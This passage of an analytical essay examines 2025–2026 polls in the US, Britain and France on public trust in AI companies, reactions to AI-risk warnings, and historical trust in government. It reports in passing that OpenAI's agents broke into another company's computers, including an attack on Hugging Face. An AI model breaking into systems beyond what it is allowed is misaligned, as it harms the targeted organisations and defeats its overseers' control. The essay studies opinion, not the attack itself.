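Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm was 44 percent in April 2025 and 55 percent in March 2026, when Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults, as Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026) reports. In September it was 53 percent. The March and September polls had margins of error of 3.3 and 3.5 points, so the margin on the change between them is

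$$\sqrt{3.3^2 + 3.5^2} \approx 4.8 \text{ points}$$

The true change was probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. A big jump in pessimism after the break-ins would have shown up, but a small one might not have. The earlier rise of 11 points is too large to be chance, and it came before anyone had heard of the attack on Hugging Face.

Other poll series fit this pattern. Reuters/Ipsos found about the same share of Americans saying AI could get out of control as in August 2025. In September 2026, 39 percent said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent a month earlier. This was the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. But the September poll had only 1,277 respondents, and if the previous month's sample was about as large, a difference of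 up to 4 points could easily be due to chance.

One explanation is that many people already expected something like this. Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) reports that 77 percent of the 4,446 adults surveyed in August 2025 worried about the use of AI to stir up political chaos, and 71 percent about permanent job losses. People who are already this worried have little room to become more so, and a break-in mostly confirms what they thought.

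The questions may also have been poorly suited to detecting a change. Hardly anyone's day-to-day life got worse because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, so answers to Quinnipiac's question could have stayed the same even if confidence in OpenAI fell sharply. A question about hacking would be better. In October, 73 percent of Americans told the ABC pollsters that there was a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, a larger share than for any other danger on the list, including job losses. That may well reflect the summer's news, but confirming it would require answers to the same question from the spring.

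The incidents probably didn't transform Americans' opinion of AI in general. They may still have changed what people thought of particular companies, or how people would respond to the next safety claim, but pollsters didn't measure either before and after the incidents.

### Who disbelieves reassurance, and who disbelieves warnings

Most Americans are skeptical of reassurance about AI. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. People with that worry would be unlikely to believe a company that said it had the risks under control.

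Polls about whether people believe the warnings are much rarer. The best one available comes from France, where Public First asked 2,094 adults about the motives of AI company employees who warn of extinction. According to Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité*, 49.2 percent thought these employees sincerely believe in the danger, while 25.4 percent thought the warnings were marketing meant to make the products look powerful. That second view was more common among people aged 25 to 34, at 34.2 percent.

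People who see warnings about AI as marketing have reason to discount them. About a quarter of French adults seem to see them that way, and about twice as many think the people giving the warnings mean what they say. But sincere people can be wrong, and the question was about employees, who may seem less self-interested than executives. Americans may not divide the same way.

Public First also found that between 22 and 33 percent of adults in the six countries it surveyed saw very low or no risk of AI destroying humanity. This is the closest measure of how many people think the warnings are exaggerated, though some of these adults may never have heard one.

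Most Americans did at least agree with what the companies were recommending. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent of people had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Fifty-five percent thought a slowdown would be good, and only 13 percent thought it would be bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) reports that a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on September 16–18 found the same preference for slowing AI development but not stopping it. Some of these people may have wanted a slowdown for years.

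Warning people about his own industry doesn't seem to have made Anthropic's Dario Amodei especially trusted. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) reported an August poll in which around 75 percent of respondents said they did not trust him, about the same as for Alphabet's Sundar Pichai. Microsoft's Satya Nadella did best, with 65 percent distrusting him. Amodei's results offer no sign that people find sources of bad news more believable, as Slovic argued they do. However, some respondents may never have heard of Amodei and still said they didn't trust him. The poll also came out before his September essay.

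### Warnings and behavior in Britain

Pollsters rarely ask what people did after hearing warnings about AI, but the polling firm Opinium did so in Britain in September 2026. Almost one in four British adults said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity. Most of them had cut back rather than stopped, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Among people aged 18 to 34, who are heavy users of AI, about a third had stopped or cut back.

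If the answers are accurate, a warning can change behavior even when people dislike the industry it comes from. In a YouGov survey covered in TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, 59 percent of Britons had an unfavorable opinion of AI companies, compared with 52 percent for arms manufacturers and 64 percent for social media companies.

The Opinium result needs some discounting, because people are poor at explaining why their habits changed and the question supplied a respectable reason. Using a chatbot less does nothing to protect a household from a runaway AI system. People may do it in protest, or because a warning has frightened them and nobody has suggested anything more useful.

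Opinion in YouGov's survey also varied with use. Among Britons who use AI every day, 41 percent viewed the companies favorably and 34 percent unfavorably. Among those who never use it, 76 percent viewed them unfavorably. Experience may win people over, or people who distrust the companies may avoid their products, which is how Slovic thought distrust sustained itself. Both are likely, and in either case a company's credibility depends partly on how well its chatbot does everyday tasks such as writing emails, which has nothing to do with the accuracy of its safety claims.

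Britons' views on AI policy seem similar to Americans'. Opinium found that 37 percent wanted a pause in the most powerful systems until safeguards are stronger, and another 18 percent wanted development stopped altogether. In the Politico poll, support for a pause was highest in Britain, at 51 percent, and lowest in Germany, at 45 percent, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. In July, before the September warnings, Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* reported that British adults increasingly thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits.

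These September polls came too early to measure the response to Burnham's "tipping point" warning at the end of November. Repeating Opinium's question would be a cheap way to find out whether a government's warning affects people more or less than a researcher's.

### Trust in Washington, 1958 and now

Civil defense officials spoke to a public that trusted the government far more than today's does. In 1958 the survey now called the American National Election Studies first included a question on how often people could trust the government in Washington to do what is right. About 73 percent answered "just about always" or "most of the time". That share was about 77 percent in 1964 but had fallen to about a quarter by 1980, after the Vietnam War and Watergate. The Pew Research Center, which continues the series, put it at 17 percent in September 2025.

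The shelter campaign of 1961 and the scientists' attack on it fell between the 1958 and 1964 surveys. If that quarrel had badly damaged trust in the federal government, the 1964 figure should have been lower than the 1958 one, but it was slightly higher. Two readings six years apart could miss a temporary dip, but the long decline came later and had much bigger causes than civil defense. The survey figures also fit the interviews of December 1961, in which people who rejected shelters still trusted Kennedy.

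The public had already stopped trusting the federal government when it proposed crisis relocation. Cities refused to plan for it, whereas in 1963 most people had welcomed public shelters. Low trust may explain the difference, but by then the Soviet arsenal was also much larger and the plan itself was worse, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of trust.

The series is an imperfect measure of credibility. It measures trust in the government to do "what is right," which is different from trust in it to tell the truth about a danger. People also tend to trust the government more when their own party holds the White House. Americans who say they distrust the federal government still listen to parts of it, including the National Weather Service during severe storms.

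In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent disapproved of how Trump handled AI, and the ABC poll found about the same. Reuters/Ipsos found that 57 percent of registered voters thought his administration did not take AI risks seriously enough, or at all. Even among Republicans, 54 percent said in the ABC poll that the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. Trump has the approval of 80 percent of Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement, but only 49 percent of other Republicans. His denials therefore probably reassure his strongest supporters but few others.

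### Does low trust leave less to lose?

The earlier worked example allows a rough check of whether a speaker whom few people believe has little to lose from one more broken promise. In that example, the audience initially thought there was a 70 percent chance that the source was careful. Suppose that chance is only 20 percent, which is loosely in line with the 24 percent of Americans who have at least some trust in AI company leaders. Everything else stays the same, including the 10 percent starting belief in danger.

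| Belief in danger after a warning | Trusted source (70% careful) | Distrusted source (20% careful) |
|---|---|---|
| People suspect carelessness, no failure yet | 33% | 15% |
| People suspect carelessness, after one wrong reassurance | 17% | 11% |
| People suspect a bias toward calm, before or after | about 50% | about 50% |

When people suspect carelessness, the trusted source loses 16 points after a wrong reassurance, while the distrusted source loses only 4. The distrusted source has less to lose only because most of the loss has already happened. Even if it has never made a public mistake, its warning raises belief in danger only from 10 percent to 15 percent.

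The bottom row is more encouraging and seems to fit the Trump administration, since most of its critics on AI say it does too little or takes the risk too lightly. If the administration suddenly told people to disconnect their computers, those critics would have good reason to listen.

It's harder to say what kind of distrust AI companies face. The 45 percent of Americans with no trust at all in the companies' leaders might think them dishonest, greedy or unable to control their own products, and Quinnipiac didn't ask which. YouGov has asked about two of these separately. In September it asked Britons how much confidence they had in AI companies "to be able to control their models" (YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026)). In November it asked Americans how trustworthy they rated the leaders of major AI companies (YouGov's *How trustworthy,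 in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026)). Asking the same people both questions would show whether those who doubt the companies' competence also doubt their honesty. The distinction matters because an honest executive's warning that he can't control a model might still be worth believing.

The best messenger may be someone outside both the government and the AI companies. In a Pew survey in October 2024, 76 percent of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests, about three times the share who trust AI company leaders. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent favored requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Yet in the Euronews poll, only 36 percent thought an independent expert body should be the one to set the rules. People seem to prefer independent checks to having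 experts in charge, although questions with several choices usually produce smaller percentages than yes-or-no questions.

An independent tester could benefit from this goodwill but might not keep it for long, because many of the scientists who know most about advanced AI work for the companies, and outside testers depend on the companies for access. Pollsters do not appear to have asked whom people would believe in an AI emergency, which is what officials planning for one would most want to know.

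### Why a single poll can't show what caused the distrust

The 74 percent who distrust AI leaders may have felt that way for years, so the poll doesn't show that the companies' failed assurances, seen alongside the July break-ins, caused the distrust. In results published in July, Bentley University and Gallup found that only 27 percent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly (Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*). That question is different, but the result suggests that much of the distrust can be explained without the break-ins.

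Even a rise in distrust between two polls would have several possible causes. Americans spent 2026 arguing about electricity prices, data centers and jobs as well as safety. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 65 percent opposed an AI data center in their own community in March, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. Someone who blames OpenAI for an electricity bill may tell a pollster that he doesn't trust its leaders without ever having heard their safety claims.

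The causation can also be reversed, because people who already dislike a company are more likely to remember its promises as false. If a pollster asks them in September what the company said in June, they may recall a firmer guarantee than anyone gave. Answers to a survey question like "Did the company's broken promise make you trust it less?" therefore mostly reflect opinions about the company.

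A better study would interview the same people several times, record who had heard a particular reassurance before it failed, and compare their loss of trust with that of similar people who hadn't heard it. Both groups would see the same electricity bills and the same news of the failure, so a larger loss among those who had heard the reassurance would suggest that hearing it caused the difference. The groups might still differ in other ways, since people who follow company announcements are unusual, so a randomized experiment would be better still.

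Public First was in the middle of its interviews when Trump called the extinction risk a hoax on September 14, so its data allow something close to an experiment. Americans who answered on the 13th couldn't have heard him, while many who answered on the 15th had. With about 690 respondents a day, comparing the two groups would reveal a change of about 5 percentage points or more in the share who saw a serious risk. People who answer a survey at once differ somewhat from those who wait, which could bias the comparison. It would also measure only how well a denial works before events have discredited it. But it would require no new interviews, because Public First already has the answers.
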